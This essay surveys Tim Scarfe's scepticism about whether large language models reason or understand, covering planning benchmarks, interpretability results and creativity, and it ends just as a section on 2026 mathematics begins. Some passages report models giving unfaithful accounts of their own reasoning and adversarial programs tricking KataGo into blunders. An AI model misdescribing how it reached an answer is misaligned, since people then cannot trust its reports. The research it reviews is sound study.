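# Tim Scarfe's skepticism about reasoning and understanding in large language models

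## Who Tim Scarfe is and where his views are on record

Tim Scarfe is an interviewer and essayist on artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a doctorate in machine learning and runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a show of long technical interviews about AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. He is a persistent sceptic about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and doubts that they reason or understand in the full sense of those words, even when their answers look good.

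Scarfe thinks that an LLM recombines patterns from its training data. The results can be impressive and useful, but he thinks the model produces them without deliberate reasoning and with only shallow understanding, so he expects it to struggle with problems that have no close relative in the data. An expert user, or a separate program that checks the answers, can supply much of what the model lacks. His fullest statement is *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), an essay written with Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham. They conclude that current systems lack the structured understanding that real creativity needs, and leave open whether later ones might have it. Scarfe has also found the argument that AI threatens human survival speculative, partly because he rates the systems' present abilities so low.

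### The show

MLST started in 2020. According to YesPress' *Machine Learning Street Talk* (2026), a profile of the company, an episode that April introduced the channel's three creators, the YouTubers Scarfe, Yannic Kilcher and Connor Shorten. They discussed POET, a method that generates learning environments and their solutions together, for 73 minutes. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, was one of the guests. In September, Scarfe and Kilcher discussed kernel methods, which are much older than the chatbot boom, for 97 minutes.

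The line-up then shrank. An early description of Machine Learning Street Talk lists Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as its managers. A later one lists Scarfe and Duggar as in charge and Kilcher as a regular. In the current one, Scarfe runs the show and Duggar makes "regular appearances" as co-interviewer. So an opinion that went out under the show's name in 2020 could have come from any of several people, but by 2026 it more probably came from Scarfe.

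MLST episodes come out as video and audio, often run well over an hour, and include chapter markers and references. The show is meant for engineers and research scientists. It has about 220,000 YouTube followers, according to YesPress. Scarfe is director of a British company, formed in May 2024, that has the show's name. Sponsors and Patreon members fund the show, and the members get extended episodes, a private Discord server and calls with the two hosts.

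In the autumn of 2026, MLST covered a wide range of subjects. Frank Hutter talked for 113 minutes about models for tabular data, and Zhengyao Jiang talked for 44 about a claim of self-improving AI by the company Weco. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, discussed who checks the proof checker. On 1 October, Shawn Wen of the voice-AI company PolyAI described how cleaning the noise out of training audio too aggressively had made a voice model worse. The show disclosed that it made that episode in partnership with PolyAI, and it also disclosed a paid NVIDIA episode in September. YesPress advises listeners to keep such disclosures in mind, which seems right because even a technically sound interview can leave out a question when it is sponsored.

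### Output and process

An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is an LLM with another round of training, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This training gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call its chain of thought. Budd and Scarfe call these models "large reasoning models".

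Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, usually with a fixed answer key. ARC-AGI, a benchmark that matters a good deal to this dispute, is a family of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Reasoning models can score far higher on it than ordinary LLMs. Budd and Scarfe report that on the first version of ARC-AGI, GPT-4.5, an ordinary LLM, scored 10.3%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%.

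Those scores measure how often the model's answers were right, not how it reached them. Chollet deliberately designed his framework to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, whatever mechanism it uses. Scarfe thinks the mechanism is what matters. He and Budd define reasoning as a deliberate, structured process, built up from parts and aimed at knowledge. In their chess example, an amateur who works through a position, makes several mistakes and picks a poor move has still reasoned, while Magnus Carlsen, who may see the best move at a glance, has not. On this definition, whether an answer is right doesn't show whether the model reasoned.

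Following a process is also not enough for intelligence. A pocket calculator follows a structured procedure when it multiplies 127,763 by 44,554, but nobody considers it very intelligent. Budd and Scarfe therefore reserve the phrase "strong reasoning" for composing new models on the fly to handle an unfamiliar problem.

Budd and Scarfe address the objection that a system's process doesn't matter if its answers are good. They illustrate it with the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of a jet and an albatross, which both fly but in different ways. They reply that other routes to intelligence may well work, but that the ones current systems use break down in revealing ways: small changes to the input cause errors, and what the systems learn in one setting doesn't carry over to another. They concede that understanding may not matter for raw performance on a fixed task, but they worry about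 situations that nobody anticipated.

That reply has a weakness. The inner workings of a large model are mostly hidden, so the case that it isn't really reasoning depends heavily on the pattern of its errors, which is again evidence about output. Budd and Scarfe have some evidence about what happens inside neural networks, but much of their argument still depends on the failures. If newer models stop failing in those ways, that part of the argument weakens, whatever one thinks of the definition. The date of each of Scarfe's statements therefore matters, because he was judging the models available at the time.

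### What Scarfe has put his name to

The first item on the record is an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk in which Scarfe and David Foster, who wrote a book on generative deep learning, discussed a public debate held in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to the show's notes, Scarfe and Foster found the panel's arguments largely speculative and agreed most with Mitchell.

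The notes are good evidence that Scarfe sided with the sceptics in 2023, but poor evidence of his reasons, because they are an unsigned third-person summary that attributes nearly every opinion to "Scarfe and Foster" together. They attribute only one criticism to Scarfe alone, and it is of LeCun, a speaker on the sceptical side. Scarfe thought LeCun's lack of detail had let the discussion slide into "philosophy".

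The next source is an essay Scarfe published on MLST's Substack in late 2023 or early 2024 about agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own course of action. The date is approximate, but he treated the company VERSES's December 2023 appeal to OpenAI as recent news. He argued that language models have no agency of their own and that goals are largely a story people tell to make sense of behaviour. The essay is better evidence of his personal convictions than the debate notes because he wrote it alone, but it predates reasoning models.

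At least one of Scarfe's opinions from that period seems to have changed. In a LinkedIn post introducing the Substack, he called it preposterous that adding a search process with a predefined goal to an LLM would create new knowledge. Two years later, he and Budd praised AlphaEvolve and credited it with novel solutions to difficult mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, LLMs propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and an evolutionary search builds on the best. Scarfe could answer that these results are clever recombinations and not inventions, a distinction he had already made in the post. Still, the two statements are hard to reconcile, and quoting the earlier one as his current view probably misrepresents him.

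The January 2026 essay is the strongest source for Scarfe's views. It runs to 38 pages before the references and covers LLMs, reasoning models and benchmarks. Scarfe wrote it with Budd, and in the foreword they recall starting from "completely different positions" and talking for about two years before they reached a common view. In a few places they mark who is speaking. Some remarks from interviews carry the initials TS, and the verdict on a piece of machine-written mathematics is marked as Budd's. The rest is fairly attributed to both, since Scarfe endorsed the text but may not have thought of every argument in it.

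### Why the interviews are weaker evidence

Hundreds of hours of Scarfe talking are available, but his remarks as an interviewer don't always show what he believes. To draw a guest out, he may state the guest's view sympathetically or press an objection he doesn't hold. Sometimes, though, his questions do express his own beliefs. He once put it to the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen that creative people have to respect the constraints of their field more, not less. On the recording alone, this could have been a provocation, but he and Budd later reprinted the exchange in support of their argument, which confirms that it was his own view.

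Episode titles are an even worse guide to Scarfe's views. On 29 July 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks that LLMs are useful for generating ideas but cannot reason their way to guaranteed answers. The podcast feed listed it as *LLMs don't reason, they memorize*. On YouTube it has run as *CHATGPT DOESN'T REASON! (Top scientist bombshell)*, and one viewer commented that this kind of title is defensible but misleading. The video has also been called *Do you think that ChatGPT can reason?*, the title Budd and Scarfe used when they cited it in January 2026. These changes reflect how a channel competes for clicks and aren't evidence of whether Scarfe changed his mind.

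Show notes also deserve some caution. When Machine Learning Street Talk released the Kambhampati episode, it apologised that the chapter list inside the audio file was wrong because of "LLM hallucination", so someone had evidently used a language model to prepare the list. The 2023 debate notes may still be a careful human summary, but this error is one more reason not to treat an unsigned paragraph in a podcast feed as Scarfe's considered wording.

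Guests' opinions are also easily misattributed to Scarfe, the host. *Highlights from the MLST podcast with Jeremy Howard* (Nick R.J., 2026) quotes Howard, an AI researcher, as saying that LLMs are quite good at combining remembered things in interesting ways and not at all good at moving outside their training distribution. Budd and Scarfe had written nearly the same thing two months earlier, but this statement is Howard's, and part of it is his account of someone else's theory of creativity.

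Four guests come up repeatedly in connection with Scarfe's doubts:

- Subbarao Kambhampati, of the July 2024 interview, is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University who studies how machines plan.
- Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She was the guest on episode 57, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why AI is harder than we think*; episode 63 came out on 22 February 2022, so hers is from before then.
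- Gary Marcus, an early guest, is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who founded the company Geometric Intelligence, later part of Uber.
- Walid Saba, also an early guest, is a computer scientist who works on the meaning of natural language.

Scarfe has hosted a run of prominent critics on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), which suggests where his curiosity lies. But he has also hosted people who worry about AI risk, and the guest list alone could give the impression that the show is about that subject. Yoshua Bengio, who argued for the motion in Toronto, has appeared more than once. In MLST's *Designing out Agency for Safe AI*, he explained why he thinks goal-seeking AI systems might be dangerous and how one might build powerful tools without giving them agency. Connor Leahy, the head of the company Conjecture and a well-known figure in the movement to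 align AI with human interests, appeared in an April 2024 episode.

### Whether his position has moved in 2026

By June 2026 the January essay had a new title and abstract. The user atomless (2026) posted the abstract, with a pointer to MLST's archive, in *why creativity cannot be interpolated*, a log entry on a website for art and technology. The main claim is still that current systems lack the capacity for genuine creativity and that the most promising path is for people and AI to create together, but the new abstract is milder about the quality of the output. In January Budd and Scarfe had called LLM outputs incoherent, because the models took the wrong path to them or no coherent path at all. In the June wording, LLMs are "convincingly coherent within any single frame" but lack a trajectory of their own, so a person has to supply the grounding that turns many voices into one perspective.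 This looks like a real concession about how good the text has become, though the argument is otherwise unchanged.

That is the latest dated statement of his general view. The autumn 2026 episodes were interviews about other people's work, and the guest list would look much the same whether or not Scarfe had changed his mind, so they can't establish that he still held this view through the second half of the year. The newest models he and Budd discussed in January were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Even then, they allowed that a result from Melanie Mitchell's research, about how well reasoning models grasp the rules behind ARC-style puzzles, might not hold for those two models.

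## Whether language models reason and plan

Budd and Scarfe define reasoning as a process, which makes it hard to test for. Their chess example shows that neither a right answer nor a wrong one establishes whether a model reasoned. A useful test needs a problem on which reasoning and recall would give different results. Subbarao Kambhampati's planning experiments are a well-known attempt to build such a test, and Budd and Scarfe rely on them heavily.

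### The N-gram comparison

Kambhampati also has a theory of what LLMs do instead of reasoning. Near the start of his July 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Prof. Subbarao Kambhampati*, he called them "N-gram models on steroids". An N-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using a table of how often each run of N words occurs in some body of text. It picks the word that most often completes the current run, so after "once upon" it will probably pick "a".

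Nobody could build such a table for long passages. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati calculated that with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 3,000-word passage has 50,000 to the power of 3,000 possible sequences. Almost none of those sequences have ever occurred, so nearly every entry in the table would be zero. An LLM with 176 billion adjustable weights has to compress the table enormously, which forces it to treat similar sequences alike. Some sequences that nobody has ever written then get a probability above zero, which is how, on Kambhampati's account, an LLM can write something new. He calls the process approximate retrieval. The model produces something that resembles the texts it compressed, rather than looking up a stored text as a database would or working out the answer.

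Budd and Scarfe accept the point about compression but dispute that an LLM is only a "stochastic parrot", a system that repeats likely word patterns. As evidence, they cite Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, another guest on the show, who compared the predictions of two small language models with those of just under 400 simple N-gram rules. The rules matched 78% of the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the predictions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

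Budd and Scarfe point out that Nguyen's rules describe the smaller model's predictions without explaining them, so the 78% figure doesn't establish that the model is mostly a parrot. For most predictions, some rule in the bank fits, but that doesn't explain why the model's choice agrees with that rule rather than another. Nguyen told the show that the model has to do "some kind of negotiation" between the rules, because any single fixed rule would fail in an unfamiliar context. Budd and Scarfe compare this to a writer who has to take four out of every five words from a list of the rules' suggestions but could still, with some effort, produce an original story. They conclude only that the match with N-gram rules can't show whether LLMs are original in that way.

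### The renaming test

Planning makes a good test because a program can check whether a plan works. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, includes Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal. LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about stacking blocks, so the group also made versions that keep the rules but change all the names.

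One such problem appears in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary terms, block d is on block c, nothing is on block a, and the goal is to get c onto a, which takes four steps.

| Ordinary wording | Renamed wording | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack d from c | Feast d from c | d is on c, nothing is on d, the hand is empty |
| Put down d | Succumb d | The hand holds d |
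| Pick up c | Attack c | c is on the table, nothing is on c, the hand is empty |
| Stack c on a | Overcome c from a | The hand holds c, nothing is on a |

In the renamed version, "d is on c" becomes "d craves c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt gives all the rules needed to solve the problem. A classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions, does equally well on both versions.

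Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM that GPT-4 got about 30% of ordinary Blocksworld plans right but almost always failed when the names in the problems were changed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a paper from Kambhampati's group, compared models on the renamed problems and found that no ordinary LLM reached 5%. Budd and Scarfe conclude that GPT-4 wasn't solving any of the tasks by reasoning, because a reasoning process would still have worked after the names were changed.

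"Any" seems too strong. On their own definition someone can reason badly, and a solver might follow the rules clumsily and rely on familiar words to keep track. People also do worse on problems without familiar content. In the Wason selection task, a psychology puzzle, most people fail to work out which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Many more succeed when a rule of the same form is about under-age drinking, and few would say that those who failed the abstract version can't reason. This reply is about process, since the point is that a fall in scores doesn't show that reasoning is absent. It doesn't explain away the size of GPT-4's fall, which is still good evidence that most of GPT-4's success depended on the wording.

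### Beyond the training data

Gary Marcus has made a more general version of this argument since 1998. He thinks neural networks generalise well within the range of their training examples and poorly outside it. In one of his early illustrations, a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0, then failed on numbers ending in 1, although a person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus returned to the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM piece about new evidence that reasoning models break down on harder puzzles, and linked it to Kambhampati's work.

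An experiment by Kambhampati and colleagues fits Marcus's prediction well. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to find paths through complicated mazes, then tested it on grids with no walls. These grids should have been trivial to solve, but the model failed on them and often wrote extremely long sequences of intermediate steps, in many cases until it reached its length limit.

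The argument is harder to apply to a commercial LLM because outsiders rarely know what is in its training data. A failure might come from the task's distance from that data, the length of the answer or something else about the task. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* is a reply to Marcus by a reader of his early work who first reproduced some of the puzzle results. As its title suggests, failure on a few puzzles is a weak basis for judging reasoning in general.

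### What reasoning models changed

Planning scores rose sharply in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. In tests by Kambhampati's group, a preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. So the model still depended on the wording, but a system that only matched familiar words should not have solved half of the renamed problems.

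Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a show that warns of human extinction from AI. Four months after the July interview was released, he spent three hours going through it in *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk* (Shapira, 2024). He spent about 26 minutes on the difference between reasoning and approximate retrieval, which is a question about process, and about 28 minutes on block stacking. He also discussed PlanBench and how future models might perform on it. That part of the dispute is only about scores, since even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model reached its answers.

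Scarfe interviewed Kambhampati again in January 2025, mainly about o1 (*Subbarao Kambhampati*, 2025). They discussed the high cost of its better results and "fractal intelligence", the tendency of such models to do very well on some problems and fail unpredictably on others.

Later models have improved much further. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models couldn't use outside tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The tasks were much harder than the usual ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, while PlanBench's problems have at most 5. The researchers also made versions of the tasks in which they replaced every name with a random string.

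| System | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues say that these results overturn the earlier finding that LLMs can't plan. That seems right as a statement about performance. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. But the models' results were uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every classical planner on tasks with repetitive patterns, such as making sandwiches for children, but solved only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34. The planners also used a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while the LLMs needed racks of specialised chips.

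Scores on renamed tasks are better evidence of how a model solves problems than ordinary scores, which reveal little about it. Budd and Scarfe argued that a reasoner should be robust to renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to passing that test, since it lost fewer than 6% of its solved tasks under renaming. GPT-5 lost about a quarter, still far better than GPT-4's near-total failure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written workings show that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse with random names on the other four. But its total fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. This makes simple recall a less likely explanation, though the check isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a domain without writing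 that down.

A sceptic could still say that the model applies standard methods. In Blocksworld, it often moves every block to the table and then builds the goal from scratch, which is a well-known but wasteful method. But carrying out that method correctly on a large problem with meaningless names requires keeping track of what each step changes, which looks like at least ordinary, step-by-step reasoning. It isn't clearly what Budd and Scarfe call strong reasoning, which requires building a new model of an unfamiliar problem while solving it.

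### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Reasoning models write pages of text before they answer, often with phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, and they use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The usual training rewards correct final answers without checking the steps, so the steps can be wrong as long as they help the model reach a correct answer.

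The researchers tested this with mazes. They trained transformers on problems that came with a correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A* follows exact rules, so they could check the steps that the trained models then wrote. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then paired each training maze with the search record of a different maze. These records didn't explain the correct paths, but models trained on them did as well as models trained on the correct records, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the records need to follow a consistent pattern but don't need to make sense.

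Other experiments support the same conclusion. In question answering, the group found that models trained on wrong steps with correct final answers did better than models trained on correct steps. Another team improved a model's solutions by training it on A* records with steps arbitrarily deleted. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt, and that the model has learned to write it because it makes a correct answer more likely.

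The evidence on larger models is more mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on leading open reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to maths questions, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. The written steps are therefore an unreliable record of the models' reasoning, though many of them did affect the answer.

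Budd and Scarfe use the work on wrong and truncated steps to suggest that reasoning models learn only to "pantomime" reasoning, but the experiments don't show that much. Kambhampati and colleagues say their main question is whether the written steps lead logically to the answer, not whether models reason like humans. A model could write nonsense and still do structured work internally that the text doesn't reveal. Even so, the researchers' warning that written steps can mislead people still holds. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's steps or a summary of them became more likely to accept its answer, even when it was wrong.

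### Looking inside a model

Anthropic's 2025 interpretability work most directly addresses the process behind a model's output. Its researchers traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, looking for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a place. They then changed some features to see what happened to the output.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, and the line then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced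 them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

These interventions show that the intermediate features helped to cause the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an LLM only ever picks a plausible next word. The Dallas case is a simple example of the kind of structured process that Budd and Scarfe ask for, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't a reasoning model.

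But choosing a rhyme one line ahead is very different from finding a plan of several hundred steps, and the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One of their other findings supports Kambhampati. To add two numbers, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. It isn't obvious what would count as evidence that any of this was "deliberate", which is also part of Budd and Scarfe's definition.

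### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati doesn't think that people should stop using LLMs for planning. He thinks they should use them to suggest plans and have something else check the suggestions. His design for this, LLM-Modulo, works as a loop:

1. The LLM receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Separate programs, called critics, test the plan. One might check that each action is possible at that point, and another that the plan reaches the goal.
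3. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and the LLM tries again.
4. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan.

If the critics are reliable and cover every requirement, any plan they accept is valid, however the LLM came up with it. But the LLM may never propose a valid plan. Someone also has to build the critics, which is easy for Blocksworld and much harder for a task such as planning a good holiday. Using another LLM as the critic brings back the original problem, because its judgement can be wrong too.

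Budd and Scarfe are enthusiastic about this design and count AlphaEvolve among its successes. They think the critics supply the grasp of the task that the LLM lacks. But the boundary between the model and the critics is less clear than it was in 2023. Kambhampati and colleagues describe reasoning models as moving the same loop into training, where an outside checker's verdicts gradually change the model's weights. If they are right, some of what the critics used to supply is now in the model.

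How much an added planning system helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared several models on PlanBench tasks, some of them renamed, with and without such a system. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and also helped the larger GPT-5.4 a great deal. It made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged about 97% either way. About 3 in 100 of Gemini's plans still fail, so a user who needs to know which ones still needs a checker.

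## Whether language models understand and can produce new knowledge

Scarfe thinks that understanding an idea means knowing how it developed, well enough to extend it to unfamiliar cases, so a model that plans well might still not understand what it is doing. Budd and Scarfe call this history the idea's phylogeny, the biologists' term for a family tree. In one of their examples, a child is told that greenhouse gases cause warming. The child knows the explanation but can't reason about the mechanism or say what would happen if things were different. They think current AI systems are in the same position.

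Budd and Scarfe argue that understanding comes in degrees, and that each degree allows a different kind of creativity. A forger who can copy the Mona Lisa but can't paint a new portrait understands only paint on canvas. Someone at that level can rearrange existing material, and they place LLMs there. A person who understands how a whole field works can discover new things within its rules, which they regard as most of human creativity, including much Nobel Prize-winning science. A person with the deepest understanding grasps their tools apart from their usual uses, and can open up a new field.

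Their best evidence that a strong performer can have shallow understanding comes from the board game Go. In 2022 researchers led by Adam Gleave trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and it won up to 97% of their games. The attacking program played Go badly but tricked KataGo into serious blunders, and a human expert learned to trick it the same way. Such attacks still worked 17.5% of the time after KataGo's developers trained it against them. KataGo isn't an LLM, but the case explains why Scarfe won't infer understanding from a high score.

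The June 2026 abstract that atomless posted defines understanding in a new way, as the ability to move between perspectives with different constraints and combine them. It distinguishes constraints built into matter or fixed in one particular system from constraints that a system models, and can therefore change, apply elsewhere and use to work out what would follow if they were different. This seems to me an improvement in one respect, because researchers can test whether a system copes with a changed rule, while it is hard to test whether a system respects an idea's history. History still matters in the new account, though, since the abstract calls for "path-dependent" representations.

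It is less clear whether Scarfe thinks producing something new requires understanding. In January he and Budd argued that creativity requires it, but later in the same essay they wrote that evolution produced the entire tree of life without any. They also wrote that a superintelligence with no knowledge of a field would be like a million monkeys at typewriters, only faster. But evolution did much better than random typing would, because selection kept what worked.

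### Two networks that draw the same skull

The emphasis on history comes mainly from Picbreeder, an experimental website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, a frequent guest of Scarfe's, ran in 2007. A visitor started with an image, looked at several variations on it and chose one to breed from. A small neural network produced each image by computing the colour of every point from its position, so choosing images gradually changed the network. Visitors could publish their images for others to continue, and one long line of choices led to an image of a skull.

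In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Stanley and colleagues examined the skull network and found it remarkably orderly. Changing one part made the mouth open and close, and changing another made an eye wink. According to Budd and Scarfe, Stanley's explanation is that the visitors weren't trying to make a skull; at some point one of them picked a symmetrical shape, and symmetry became a rule in the network that all later images inherited.

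The researchers then used stochastic gradient descent to train the same kind of network to draw the finished skull directly. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The resulting picture was almost identical, but the network had no such orderly parts. Kumar and colleagues call its internal structure "fractured" and "entangled".

This is good evidence that two networks can produce the same output in very different ways, and that how a network arrives at a solution can matter. It is much weaker evidence about LLMs. Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison "wasn't exactly fair", because a network that only has to draw one picture can memorise it and doesn't need to learn about mouths or eyes. They add that diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, do learn interesting representations when their training set is too large to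 memorise.

Kambhampati's point about compression implies that an LLM's training set is also too large to memorise, so the diffusion models are probably the better comparison. The features for Texas and "rabbit" that Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that at least some of an LLM's internal structure is orderly, but nobody knows how much. The skull experiment can't determine this, and Budd and Scarfe went beyond its evidence when they blamed the incoherence of LLM output on the path that training took.

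### Saba and the missing text

Walid Saba's argument is about language rather than networks. In a 2021 essay for The Gradient, he pointed out that speakers leave out whatever they can expect their listeners to know. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The two adjectives appear in much the same contexts, so Saba argued that a model can't use word statistics to determine which object is meant. A listener works it out from knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container, which people rarely write down. Saba concluded that machine learning compresses text, while understanding requires the reverse, filling in what the speaker left out.

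This prediction held up poorly. The trophy sentence is a standard example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of such puzzles, and by 2019 language models could solve about 90% of them. Models can apparently pick up shared knowledge from the traces it leaves across billions of sentences, even if hardly anyone states it outright.

Saba softened his position somewhat after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 paper he credited LLMs with a successful strategy, reverse-engineering language from the bottom up at a very large scale. He still denied that they understand language, because whatever they learn is scattered across billions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. He also listed kinds of sentence from which they still drew wrong inferences. He proposed using the same bottom-up strategy to build models out of explicit symbols. His remaining objection is mostly about how knowledge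 is represented in a model, which is narrower than his original objection and much harder to test.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

In October 2025 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues published a more direct test. They asked o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state each puzzle's rule in words. ConceptARC uses coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, each built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "above".

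The best model scored 77.7%, against 73% for humans. But Budd and Scarfe stress that the models' correct answers relied on an unintended rule far more often than the humans' did. Such a rule may fit the examples by luck and fail on the next variation, which is the weakness they would expect from a system that relies on superficial patterns.

However, a sceptic can't easily rely on both this result and Kambhampati's warning about reasoning models. The study depends on models' descriptions of their own rules, and Kambhampati warns that such text may not reflect how models reach their answers. Some models may have used the intended rule and described it badly, or described the intended rule and used a different one. The errors also went in both directions. When the researchers presented the puzzles as images instead of text, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models often stated the right rule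 and then failed to apply it.

Scores on ARC-AGI itself have risen very quickly. GPT-4.5 scored 0.8% on the second, harder version. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model Budd and Scarfe cited, had scored 54.2%, and the following month Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Someone would have to repeat Mitchell's test on the newer models to learn which rules they use, because these scores don't show that.

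Some of the gains on ARC-AGI came from adding a checker to a language model. In July 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 50% on the public version of the first benchmark by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs and running them to see which ones solved the worked examples. In December 2025 the company Poetiq did something broadly similar with Gemini 3 on the second benchmark. It became the first team to pass 50%, beating Gemini 3 Deep Think at half the cost. Budd and Scarfe count both as successes for LLM-Modulo.

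### What Scarfe would count as new

Solving a puzzle doesn't produce new knowledge, since the puzzle's author already knew the answer. Whether LLMs can create anything new depends partly on how creativity is defined. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish creativity judged by output from creativity judged by process, and find that LLM agents can be creative in their output while lacking important parts of the process. Scarfe's view is similar, except that he is also unimpressed by much of the output.

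Early measurements were mixed. GPT-4 did better than people on three tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a common object. People did somewhat better on MacGyver, a test of practical ingenuity with problems such as heating leftover pizza using an iron, a hairdryer and other things from a hotel room. Human writers also scored consistently higher than ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the Creativity Index, which measures how hard it is to rebuild a text from snippets of existing ones.

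Budd and Scarfe think that even the novelty LLMs produce is an accident. They argue that a model that met its training objective perfectly would reproduce its training data word for word, so it writes something new only because it falls short. They compare it to a person who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and fails, technically producing a new book. I don't find this convincing as an argument about what the models can do. Evolution selects only for successful reproduction, yet it produced people who write novels. The argument also fits reasoning models poorly, because their extra training rewards correct answers rather than copying.

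In January 2026 Scarfe and Budd had better grounds for doubting the models' mathematics. Reasoning models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI judged that only the sixth needed creativity and abstraction. GPT-5 Pro had improved a theorem in a paper on convex optimisation. Budd, the mathematician of the pair, thought its proof applied tricks already in the paper in a standard way, and he found the human authors' later improvement stronger and more creative. He and Scarfe quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that such models "told us nothing profound we didn't know already".

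They made an exception for AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. The saving grows with size because the method also works on larger matrices divided into blocks, so multiplying two 16×16 matrices takes 48² multiplications instead of 49². AlphaEvolve combines an LLM with a search process and a predefined goal. Scarfe had earlier called it preposterous that this combination could produce new knowledge. So by January he had retreated to the narrower claim that reasoning models hadn't produced anything profound by themselves.

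### The mathematics of autumn 2026

That claim no longer held by the end of the year. Much of the new work concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture is that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays very close to its expected value.

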